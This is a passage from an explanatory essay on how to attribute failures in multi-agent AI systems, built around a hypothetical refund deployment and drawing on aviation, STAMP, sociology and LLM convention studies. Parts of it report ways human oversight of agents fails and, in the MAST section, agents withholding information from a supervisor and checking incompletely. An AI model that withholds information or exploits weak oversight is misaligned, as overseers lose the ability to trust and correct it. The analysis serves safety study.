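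That range assumes that a rejection stops one payment and does nothing else. Suppose instead that the supervisor can post corrections in the notes file. Suppose also that the 40 wrong payments are spread evenly over five days, 8 a day, and that a correction works as well as the nightly wipe, which leaves about 1 a day. If the supervisor posts a correction before work starts on Wednesday, the week ends with about 2 × 8 + 3 × 1 = 19 wrong payments. Most of the payments this prevents are for $500 or less, so the supervisor would never have seen them.

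A supervisor who can correct the agents' drafts probably belongs inside the unit, because the drafts affect the corrections and the corrections affect later drafts. A replay couldn't reuse the original corrections, just as it couldn't reuse a warranty team's entries if that team was responding to the refund workers' notes.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

A well-known argument for treating people and their tools as one unit comes from aviation. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins studied how airline crews prepare to land the MD-80, a mid-sized jet. His approach, distributed cognition, holds that a group of people and their instruments can process information in ways that studying each person's mind separately can't explain.

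An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight. As the plane slows to land, the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps, or the wings will stop producing enough lift. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. Extending the panels at too high a speed puts a strain on them, so the crew has to match settings to speeds fairly precisely. They do it roughly like this:

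1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the crew isn't too busy, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a display and opens a booklet of speed cards at the page for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum of 227 knots with everything retracted and 177 with only the slats out. It gives 128 as the landing speed with the flaps fully extended.
2. That pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of an airspeed dial.
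3. As the plane slows and the needle nears a bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the next setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever.

By the third step, neither pilot has to recall the speeds. They only have to see where the needle is and know which setting goes with each bug. Hutchins calls this the cockpit's memory because the crew stores information in the system and later uses it to organise their work. The reliability of this memory depends on the cards and bugs as well as on the pilots. For example, an interruption is much more likely to make a pilot forget a number than to move a bug.

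Choosing the cockpit as the unit also makes some of the research easier. A psychologist studying one pilot has to infer what is in that pilot's mind, but an observer in the cockpit can see the card and the speed bugs and hear the pilots read out the speeds. Hutchins made more than 100 flights as an observer.

The refund engineers have a similar advantage. They can't observe the supervisor's reasoning, but they can narrow down what it could have been by reading the notes, the drafts and whatever the approval screen showed. If nothing on the screen mentioned that the customer had opened the goods, the supervisor probably didn't consider that.

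### Does the cockpit really remember?

Hutchins argues that the bugs change what a pilot has to do rather than improve the pilot's memory. He is responding to the objection that only the pilots remember anything and the bugs are just memory aids. Instead of remembering each speed, reading the dial and comparing the two numbers, a pilot with bugs only has to judge whether a needle is close to a marker. The crew gets the same result by a different process, which depends on the bugs.

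Philosophers such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object more generally that something can interact closely with a person's thinking without being part of it. They may be right about thinking, but we don't need to settle that to explain behaviour. Craver's test for the working parts of a mechanism, for instance, doesn't require the parts to think. Moving a bug changes when the crew extends the flaps, and a heavier plane changes where the crew sets the bug. An explanation of why the flaps came out on time therefore has to include the bugs, whether or not we call the process remembering.

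Hutchins's account is also a limited description. He calls it somewhat stylised, and it covers a normal landing. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* argues that his paper and a later one improve on studies of individual pilots but don't fully describe how the crew and cockpit work together.

The cockpit example shows that a person can be part of a larger unit, but not that everyone who deals with a system is part of it. The two pilots read or set nearly everything that represents the speeds. The refund supervisor sees a fifth of the refunds, one draft at a time, and never reads the notes file. If we ask how the misreading spread, the supervisor is more like an air traffic controller, who instructs the crew but doesn't set their speed bugs. But if we ask why ten wrong refunds were approved, a better unit is the supervisor together with the draft and the approval screen.

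### The supervisor as a controller

That unit still leaves out the firm, which decided what the supervisor would see. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is designed to include such decisions. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) treats safety as a problem of control: accidents happen when the controls on a system don't keep its behaviour within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly.

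A controller is a person, program or organisation that directs a process. It issues control actions, such as "open the valve", and receives feedback about what happened. It chooses its actions using a process model, which represents the current state of the process and how it can change. A human controller's process model is a mental model. Someone who supervises automation needs a model of both the automation and the process it controls.

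In the refund deployment, the supervisor receives drafts above $500 as feedback and sends back approvals or rejections as control actions. The payment tool carries out the approvals. One level down, the checker controls the workers by passing or rejecting their drafts. One level up, the firm controls the supervisor and the agents through the $500 limit, the file permissions and the design of the approval screen. The firm gets its feedback from the audit, which arrived after the week was over.

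Leveson lists four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Suppose the supervisor knows nothing about the notes file and learns of wrong payments only through the audit.

| Condition | The refund supervisor |
|---|---|
| A goal | Approve only refunds that the policy allows |
| The ability to affect the process | Can reject drafts above $500, but 30 of the 40 wrong payments were at or below the limit |
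| A model of the process | Assumes that the checker judges drafts by the policy alone, when it also relies on the workers' notes |
| A way to learn the state of the process | Sees each draft, but doesn't learn which approvals were wrong until the audit |

The supervisor fully meets only the first condition. The last two failures resemble one that Leveson describes at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator showed that a valve had moved as the operators had commanded when it hadn't, because the indicator was wired to register only that the valve had received power. Similarly, a label reading "passed by checker" would show that the checker had run, but not that the refund met the policy.

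Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways a control action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a command too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The ten wrong approvals were unsafe commands. The necessary command that was missing was a correction to the note, which nobody at the firm had the job of making.

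### What the method has found in AI systems

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) applies STAMP's method of accident analysis to a real case, in which a health system used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The health system automatically enrolled patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to doctors for evaluation. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups of patients use essential services less than they need to, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Black patients in the programme were much sicker than white patients with the same scores.

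Walsh and Schulker found several flaws in the control structure that an explanation limited to the algorithm would have left out. Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback on the results of the algorithm's decisions. The doctors and administrators also didn't know how it assigned scores, although their medical and social knowledge could have improved its design.

Walsh and Schulker considered giving doctors more of the decision, but concluded that this would help only if the doctors didn't share the algorithm's bias. The refund firm's checker has a similar weakness, because it reads the same notes as the workers it checks.

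Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for possible failures before an accident. They applied STPA, STAMP's method of hazard analysis, and two related methods to a generic AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent. The main controllers were a safety oversight team, the engineers and the agent, and the process they controlled was the company's code. The engineers controlled the agent and were themselves under the oversight team's control. The analysis found several ways in which human oversight could fail:

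- The oversight team could shut down an agent too late, either because the warning reached them late or because their own procedures took too long.
- The public documents didn't name anyone with the authority to pause or restrict the agents. They named someone who could expand a deployment, but nobody who could reduce it.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so they might check whether the code matched the explanation instead of judging it independently.

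The first problem depends on how quickly people can act, and the third on what they see. A test of the model alone wouldn't reveal either. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and didn't confirm that any of these failures occur in practice. A developer might also have someone who can pause its agents, even if its public documents don't mention it.

They add that other analysts would probably draw different control structures from the same sources, so the method doesn't identify one correct unit. In Leveson's general diagram, the structure goes up to Congress. The analyst has to decide where to stop based on the question. If we ask why the ten approvals went through, the design of the approval screen may matter, but the legislature almost certainly doesn't.

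*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP will be as useful for AI. It also warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to mistake passing it for being safe.

### How much difference approval makes

Neither Walsh and Schulker nor Carlucci and colleagues measured how often people overrule AI systems, and that rate alone wouldn't show how much human approval changes the outcome. The refund supervisor rejected 2 of 200 drafts, or 1%. Twelve drafts were wrong, so the supervisor caught one in six. If only the two rejected drafts had been wrong, the same 1% rate would have meant that the supervisor caught every error.

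Let q be the share of wrong drafts above $500 that the supervisor catches. Then:

wrong payments = 30 + 12 × (1 − q)

The replay without a supervisor corresponds to q = 0 and has 42 wrong payments. The actual week corresponds to q = 1/6 and has 40. Even at q = 1, the 30 wrong payments that never reached the supervisor would remain.

The firm might respond by requiring approval for every refund. The supervisor would then see all 42 wrong drafts. A supervisor who catches one in six would stop 7 of them and leave 35 wrong payments, still far more than the nightly wipe leaves.

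The catch rate might also fall, because the supervisor would have 1,000 drafts to read instead of 200. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, warn that people who get too many confirmation requests become used to approving them. They propose automatically blocking clearly unacceptable actions, allowing safe ones, and asking a person only about ambiguous or high-stakes cases. They checked a version of this proposal with a formal model of an agent and its tools, not with human users, so their results aren't evidence about how many errors people would catch.

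The checker's approval could also make the supervisor less likely to question a draft. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that an organisation's rules can give a machine's outputs authority even if the machine doesn't understand its role as a person would. The refund engineers could test for this effect on the supervisor by hiding the checker's verdict on some drafts and comparing how often the supervisor catches errors with and without it.

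### Cause and blame

The small effect of the approval step on the week's total doesn't show whether the supervisor is to blame for the ten wrong approvals.

Leveson argues that investigators who trace an accident backwards often stop when they reach someone suitable to blame. In her review of recent aerospace accidents involving software, most of the reports stopped after assigning blame, usually to the operators. One of her examples is an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo, but the navigation computer used that letter for a different beacon, and the plane turned towards the mountains. The wrong turn could be explained by the pilot's failure to check the new course, which puts the fault in the cockpit. It could also be explained by factors outside the cockpit, such as the chart and the computer using different names for the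 beacon, or the airline not having trained its crews to expect this.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with little control over an automated system may similarly take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. This could easily happen to the refund supervisor. The logs show who approved the ten payments, while the firm's decision to let the checker read the workers' notes is recorded only as a setting in a file. A vendor who blames a careless supervisor is taking advantage of how much easier the approvals are to see than that decision.

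But some supervisors are careless. Two supervisors might each catch 2 of the 12 wrong drafts. One has the policy on the screen and ten minutes per request, but approves most requests without reading them. The other has one minute per request and sees only the worker's summary, which cites a ruling on opened goods. Removing either one raises the total from 40 to 42, so the replay can't distinguish between them. A more useful test would give the second supervisor the policy and ten minutes per request, and count how many of the 12 they catch.

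## What sociology says: individuals, relations and groups

Sociologists have argued for more than a century about whether to explain social outcomes by what individuals do or by larger units such as groups and institutions. Engineers face a similar choice when they attribute a failure to one agent or to a group of agents. Many of the sociologists' arguments also apply to AI agents, but some change when the agents are copies of one model.

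### Coleman's diagram

Analytical sociology explains social outcomes by describing the mechanisms that produce them. Peter Hedström, a leading analytical sociologist, defines a social mechanism in *Dissecting the Social* (2005) as a set of entities and activities linked so that they regularly bring about a particular type of outcome. Machamer and colleagues give a similar definition, but for Hedström the core entities are people and the core activities are their actions.

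The school often uses a diagram from James Coleman's *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). It has four arrows, which Coleman illustrated with Max Weber's claim that Protestantism helped capitalism to develop:

1. The top arrow runs from one social fact to another. Protestant doctrine spread, and capitalism followed. This reports a connection but doesn't explain it.
2. The downward arrow runs from a social fact to individuals. People who grew up with the doctrine came to see hard work as a duty.
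3. The bottom arrow runs from individuals' attitudes to their actions. These people worked steadily and reinvested what they earned.
4. The upward arrow runs from individuals' actions to a new social fact. Together, the actions of many such people produced a capitalist economy.

In *Causal Mechanisms in the Social Sciences* (2010), Hedström and Ylikoski call the last three arrows situational, action-formation and transformational mechanisms. The upward arrow is often the hardest to explain. Coleman thought Weber had neglected it, because a capitalist economy needs employers and workers whose activities fit together, and having many industrious people doesn't guarantee that.

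In the refund week, the top arrow runs from the notes, which lasted from day to day, to the 40 wrong payments. The downward arrow runs from the lasting notes to what each agent has in its context. On Tuesday, for example, the other worker and the checker read Monday's misreading. The bottom arrow runs from that context to the agents' actions, as the worker drafts refunds for opened goods and the checker passes them. The upward arrow runs from these actions to the week's total. A wrong payment needs both a bad draft and a pass, so the total isn't a simple sum of the actions, and cutting the checker off from the notes reduces it to 12 even if the workers go on misreading the rule.

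The diagram starts with a fact about the group, but the misreading started with one worker. Including that first step requires going through the diagram more than once, because each day's notes affect the next day's.

### The argument for individuals

Methodological individualism is the view that explanations of social outcomes should go through individuals. A simple version of the argument is:

1. Social facts affect outcomes only through what individuals do.
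2. A good explanation describes how a cause produced its effect.
3. Thus a good explanation of a social outcome goes through individuals.

Ylikoski, who is not an individualist, accepts something close to the first premise. He thinks an organisation influences its members only through other members, whatever their rank. Similarly, the firm's refund policy has no effect until an agent or the supervisor applies it.

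Explaining the connection through individuals also helps to predict when the top arrow will stop holding. Lasting notes lead to wrong payments only while the agents follow the notes. If the engineers told every agent to check each note against the policy, the connection might disappear. Someone who knew only that lasting notes go with wrong payments wouldn't expect that.

Critics object that groups and institutions can be causes in their own right. For example, people can have good evidence that weak bank regulation helped cause the 2008 financial crisis without describing what each banker was thinking. Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, agrees that institutions depend on people but denies that every explanation must therefore describe those people. Jepperson and Meyer (2011), in *Multiple Levels of Analysis and the Limitations of Methodological Individualisms*, argue that in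 Weber's example Protestantism could also have promoted capitalism by changing organisations and institutions, and that Coleman's path through believers' values is only one of several.

The second premise also seems too strong. Ylikoski points out that the facts an explanation cites must be true, but they need not have been explained themselves. Otherwise, we couldn't explain anything by citing people's decisions until we had explained those decisions. The fact that the notes lasted from day to day can therefore explain why there were 40 wrong payments and not 5, even if the engineers don't yet know how each agent used the notes.

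Another objection is that relations can explain what individuals' traits cannot. In the replay that reduced the total from 40 to 12, the engineers changed only the checker's access to the file, and the agents kept the same models and instructions. Ylikoski gives a human example, the "structural hole", a position between two networks that have no other connection. Someone in that position can get information that equally able colleagues can't.

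How many members of a group have a trait can also affect what the group does. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once enough others are rioting. One person needs no others, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs one other is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first person riots alone, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

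Individualists can reply that a full list of the thresholds predicts both outcomes, and that relations are always relations between individuals. Hedström's own position, structural individualism, treats relations as an essential part of the explanation. This is a good reply, but individualists who make it concede most of what matters for choosing a unit. An explanation can describe what individuals do without any one of them being its unit. For example, the explanation of the 40 wrong payments has to include two workers, a checker and how the notes file connected them.

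The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much detail to give. Ylikoski takes a pluralist view and denies that there is a single individual level that every social explanation must reach. A friendship, for example, is large-scale to a psychologist but small-scale to someone studying the social networks in a town.

### If the individuals are copies

Sociologists often explain why two people acted differently in the same situation by citing differences in their traits. The firm's two workers have the same weights and, we assume, the same prompt. Apart from randomness in the model's outputs, they differ only in what they have read and written, some of which came from other agents. Their history therefore has to explain much of what personal traits would explain in people.

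The first premise of the individualist's argument mostly holds for AI agents, because a notes file still has no effect unless an agent reads it. But an update to the model changes every instance at once, without any instance affecting another. An individualist must therefore decide whether "the individual" is the instance or the model, a choice that doesn't arise with people.

Copies also make it much easier to describe how individuals produce an outcome. A sociologist has to infer people's beliefs and desires from limited evidence, but an engineer can give a model any history and record its response as often as necessary. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for a game with two possible answers, in which agents remember up to five encounters. Each encounter can go four ways, so the number of possible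 memories is:

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

For each of these memories, they stored in a table the probability that the model would give each answer. Simulated agents that used this table behaved much like agents that ran the model. Within the game, the table fully describes how an individual behaves.

People who leave a group usually keep some of its habits. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* notes that interaction doesn't change an agent's weights, so behaviour the agent picked up from a group may disappear when its context is lost. Engineers can therefore test whether a group's history matters by restarting one agent with an empty context and checking whether it behaves differently.

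### Groups with a preference that their members lack

The two-answer game is a version of one that Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used to test whether agents would develop a shared convention without central coordination (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Their main experiment used groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of the same ten letters, which served as names. If the choices matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.

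The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a larger group. It included the agent's last five encounters and listed the letters in a new random order each time so that no letter benefited from its position. With all four models tested, the groups came to agree on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200 agents.

In a simpler version, the agents chose between Q and M. Agents with empty memories chose each letter about half the time, but the groups favoured M. In another experiment, the group began by agreeing on one letter, and the experimenters introduced agents that always chose the other. The last two columns give the smallest number of these committed agents that overturned the convention.

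| Model | First choices for M | Groups settling on M, of 40 | Needed to overturn Q | Needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Claude's result is weak evidence of a bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The other three results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The Llama 3.1 groups gave up Q without any committed agents.

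Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how a model responds to its history. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. But by the third encounter, it no longer treated the letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

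"Unbiased when tested alone" therefore means unbiased with an empty memory. The experimenters could find the asymmetry by giving a single agent different histories, but to predict which letter wins, they would also need to know how often each history occurs. At the second encounter, Llama 3.1 agents chose Q slightly more often than M, yet M won all 40 times.

Other agents help create those histories, so explaining why M wins requires both the model's responses and the pattern of encounters. The group is a better unit for that question than any single agent. But an explanation of why every Llama 3.1 group settled on M when some Claude groups settled on Q has to include the difference between the models, because the game was the same for both.

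The size of the group can also change the outcome. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African". In groups of increasing size, the share of runs that ended in agreement on "African" went from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For very large groups, the following equation describes how memories change:

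rate of change of xₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j) − xₖ

Here xₖ is the share of agents that have memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The model's responses and the rules of the game determine every P, so an engineer could work them all out without running a group. The x's describe the group, not any single agent. An individualist can fairly say that the equation contains only individuals and their encounters, but a complete account of one individual still isn't enough, because it leaves out the x's.

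### Did interaction produce the conventions?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that agreement is trivial, because a rule in the simulation's code makes a letter that has succeeded more likely to succeed again. They also suspect that the game was in the models' training data and that the models reproduce the published result. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice.

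In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models they questioned all took the game to have just two players. If every agent had stuck with the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Recognising the game also doesn't explain why groups prefer M to Q, or how a committed minority can overturn a convention.

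This seems right about the preference for M. It is less decisive about agreement itself, because a model that learned about conventions from its training data might copy its partners for that reason. But that matters little for choosing a unit, because the letter the agents settle on can still depend on which agents meet, wherever their habits came from.

A bigger problem is that copies might agree without influencing one another much. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game on 12 open-weight models, ten of which usually formed conventions. In his first version, every agent saw the names in the same order, and the agents agreed largely because they already shared a preference. When he gave each agent its own order, seven of the eight models he retested still agreed in every run, but they took about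 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.

Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this doesn't undermine their result. But it shows that agreement among copies is poor evidence of interaction unless the experimenter has ruled out a shared preference. Small changes to the prompt can also have large effects. When Bin Tareaf presented the agents' persona as a table instead of a sentence, the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention fell from 90% to zero, so the explanation should also include the harness.

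*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports that 24 GPT-4o agents converged on a name without any rewards. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's chance of adopting an opinion depends on how many others hold it, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. With Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini, the majority's influence generally stayed the same or increased slightly as group size grew.

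*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) put different models in the same group and found that the group adopted the stronger model's convention. A model's strength relative to others in its family predicted its influence, but the paper leaves open whether the underlying tendency can be measured without running the group. If it can, tests of single models could reveal much more about groups than they do now.

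### The person and the situation

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* cites the convention experiments in support of an interactionist approach. Psychologists have long debated whether people's behaviour depends more on their stable traits or on their situation, and interactionists study how the two combine. For an agent, the "person" is what its model learned in training, and the "situation" is its prompt and its history with other agents. The paper recommends studying how these combine through causal experiments and measures of how information moves between agents. It also calls for a "sociology of machines", which would start from theories about people without assuming that they fit agents.

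The paper considers the objection that models trained on similar data, to satisfy similar preferences, will all behave alike. It replies that even identical agents can produce different collective outcomes, depending on how they start and how they interact. For example, 26 of the Claude groups settled on M and 14 on Q, although they all had the same model and the same rules.

The approach is sensible, but the paper reports no new experiments. Andrea Baronchelli is an author of both this paper and the convention studies, so it isn't independent support for them. The paper also proposes benchmarks that isolate the contributions of person and situation, which has the same problem as dividing the 40 wrong payments into a share for each cause. M wins because of how the model responds to the histories that occur, so the win can't be divided into one share for the responses and another for the histories.

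### Mechanisms that need no bounded whole

Jaakko Kuorikoski (2009), in *Two Concepts of Mechanism*, distinguishes two meanings scientists give to "mechanism". One is a system of parts, such as a cell, in which each part does a particular job. Researchers study it by taking it apart, at least in thought, to find out which part does what. The other is an abstract form of interaction that can recur among very different things. Researchers study it with simple models that leave out most detail.

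A cascade is a mechanism of the second kind. In Granovetter's riot example, each person who joins makes it easier for the next to join. A bank run is similar when each withdrawal makes other depositors more nervous. The explanation works even if the rioters have much stronger ties to their families than to one another and the crowd disperses within an hour, because it depends on how each person responds to the number already rioting.

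A good explanation therefore doesn't always need a causally unified group. Suppose agents at 100 firms read the same public forum, and one of them posts the misreading about opened goods. Some of the others adopt it and repeat it in their own posts. Each agent still depends mainly on its own firm's files and tools, so the agents lack causal unity. But the cascade of posts explains why firms with no other connection made the same mistake. Engineers can test this explanation by deleting the first post in a replay, which should prevent many of the later errors if the cascade caused them, but would make little difference if all the agents misread the rule because they ran on the same model.

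The abstract pattern leaves out details that an engineer may need. Calling the refund week a cascade explains why one misreading led to many errors, but not why there would have been 12 errors instead of 40 if the checker had been unable to read the notes. Explaining that difference requires a description of the particular system, including who had access to the file.

The convention experiments can illustrate both concepts. Flint Ashery and colleagues compared their groups with a simple mathematical model in which agents remember names and discard the alternatives after a match. This model reproduced the way agreement grew without containing any language models, so the form of interaction is enough to explain why a convention appears. But the basic version of the model treats all names alike, so we need the language models' own responses to explain why the convention was M.

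## What organisation theory says: roles, rules and coordination

Organisation theorists study groups set up for a purpose, which resemble the refund firm more than crowds or bank runs do. They often explain behaviour through roles, routines and divisions of labour. A role is a position that different people or agents can fill. A routine is a pattern of actions that several members repeat together, such as drafting, checking and paying a refund. A division of labour is how an organisation splits its work into roles. Any of these can stay the same while everyone involved changes. If a hospital ward loses information at every morning handover, whoever is on duty, the handover routine explains the losses better than any one nurse.

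An AI agent's role depends mostly on the prompt and permissions in its harness, so engineers can change the role and the model that fills it independently. In the refund replays, removing the checker's access to the notes file, which changed its role, prevented far more wrong payments than giving the workers a different model. This suggests that roles matter more than the models that fill them, but the engineers never tried a different model as the checker. A model that compared every note with the policy might have caught the misreading without any change of role.

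### Four problems of organising

In *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014) wanted a way to tell whether new theories are needed to explain organisations such as Wikipedia, Linux and Oticon, a Danish hearing-aid maker. They argue that every organisation has to solve four problems: dividing its goal into tasks, allocating the tasks to members, providing rewards and providing information. Billinger and Workiewicz (2019) explain that, by the resulting criterion, a form of organising is new only if it solves at least one of these problems differently from other organisations with similar goals.

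The refund firm faces all four.

| Problem | The firm's solution | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Sorting, drafting, checking, approving and paying | Nobody had the task of comparing the notes with the policy |
| Allocating tasks | The planner assigns requests, and drafts above $500 go to the supervisor | 30 of the 40 wrong payments never reached a person |
| Providing rewards | Training and instructions for the agents, wages for the supervisor | Unknown |
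| Providing information | The notes file, the drafts and the approval screen | The checker received a worker's misreading as if it were a ruling |

Rewards are the hardest to carry over from people to agents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares firms with agent systems and traces a firm's incentives to contracts and an agent's to a reward function. A checker whose training favoured agreement might pass drafts too readily, as might an employee paid for each draft passed. The engineers did not test this in their replays. They also never changed the division of labour, for example by adding an agent to compare the notes with the policy, so the replays show that information mattered but not that it mattered most.

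Some designers build roles around what each agent may know. Waites's *Artificial organisations* describes a document-writing system in which a Composer drafts the text, a Corroborator with full access to the sources checks the facts, and a Critic without that access judges the argument. Over 474 tasks, the Corroborator reported fabrication in 52% of drafts, and quality rose by 79% over an average of 4.3 rounds of feedback. When a task could not be done without fabrication, the system moved over several rounds from attempting it towards honestly refusing. The study had no comparison group, so repeated revision might have produced these improvements without the separate roles, and Waites calls for controlled studies.

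The refund firm did the opposite when it gave the checker the same notes as the workers. But restricting information isn't always safer. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* attributed the groups' worse behaviour partly to compartmentalisation. Both findings could be right, because a checker may judge more independently without the workers' notes, while a worker that sees only its own task may not notice that the whole job breaks a rule.

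### Loose coupling

Karl Weick's *Educational Organizations as Loosely Coupled Systems* (1976) describes organisations whose parts respond to one another but remain distinct. A school's principal and counsellor, for example, can affect each other, but the effect may be weak, slow, rare or limited to a few matters. Loose coupling is close to near-decomposability, though Weick was more interested in what an organisation gains and loses by it.

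Loose coupling makes a fault in one part less likely to spread, but improvements also spread less easily. The refund firm's notes file coupled the workers and the checker tightly, so a single misreading reached all of them. The nightly wipe loosens the coupling, but it would also delete a correct ruling that had taken a worker an hour to reach.

Two parts can be tightly coupled in one respect and loosely in another. The planner affects the workers with every request it sends them, but it may have almost no effect on how they read the rule about opened goods. An explanation of one worker's backlog on Wednesday probably has to include the planner, but an explanation of the misreading of that rule may not need to.

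### Keeping to one level

Researchers who study organisations have to decide whether a claim concerns individuals, teams or whole firms. Katherine Klein, Fred Dansereau and Rosalie Hall argued in *Levels Issues in Theory Development, Data Collection, and Analysis* (1994) that researchers should state the level of their theory, then measure and analyse the data in a way that fits that level.

Suppose an engineer claims that shared notes files make refund deployments less accurate. One firm's deployment has a shared file and another's doesn't. Each pays 1,000 refunds in a week, and the first gets 40 wrong while the second gets 20 wrong. If the 2,000 payments were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But the claim is about deployments, and there are only two. A single misreading that the second firm happened to avoid that week could account for all 20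 extra errors. The engineer can still record individual payments, but needs to compare many deployments to support the claim.

The group's average reading of the return period describes each agent only if the agents agree, so a theory that treats the group as having one reading needs evidence of that agreement.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known data on how groups of agents fail. The data consist of 1,642 traces from seven open-source systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, HyperAgent imitates a team of engineers, and OpenManus and Magentic-One are general-purpose. AG2 is a toolkit for building conversations between agents, and the seventh system is a set of agents for AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The systems ran on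 models from early 2025 or before and failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks.

Six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and built a list of failures without starting from a theory. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
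| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Acting at odds with its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
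| Task verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of all the failures found, not of traces. In one example of withheld information, an agent that handled a phone app knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. In an example of incomplete checking, ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

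Three annotators labelled 15 traces in rounds of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On two systems that hadn't been used to build the taxonomy, it was 0.79. The annotators had refined the definitions together, so outsiders might agree less. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. It missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts hadn't marked 17% of the failures it reported.

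Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from the design of the organisation rather than the limits of individual agents. The labels alone can't establish that, because they describe what happened in a trace, while the names of the groups they are sorted into assign a cause. For example, the largest item under "inter-agent misalignment" is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its own action, which can happen without a second agent.

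Their redesigns of ChatDev are better evidence. In one run, the agent playing the chief product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check of the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%, with the same model throughout. The second test used 30 programming problems, so the gain was about five programs at most. Success rates remained low after the changes.

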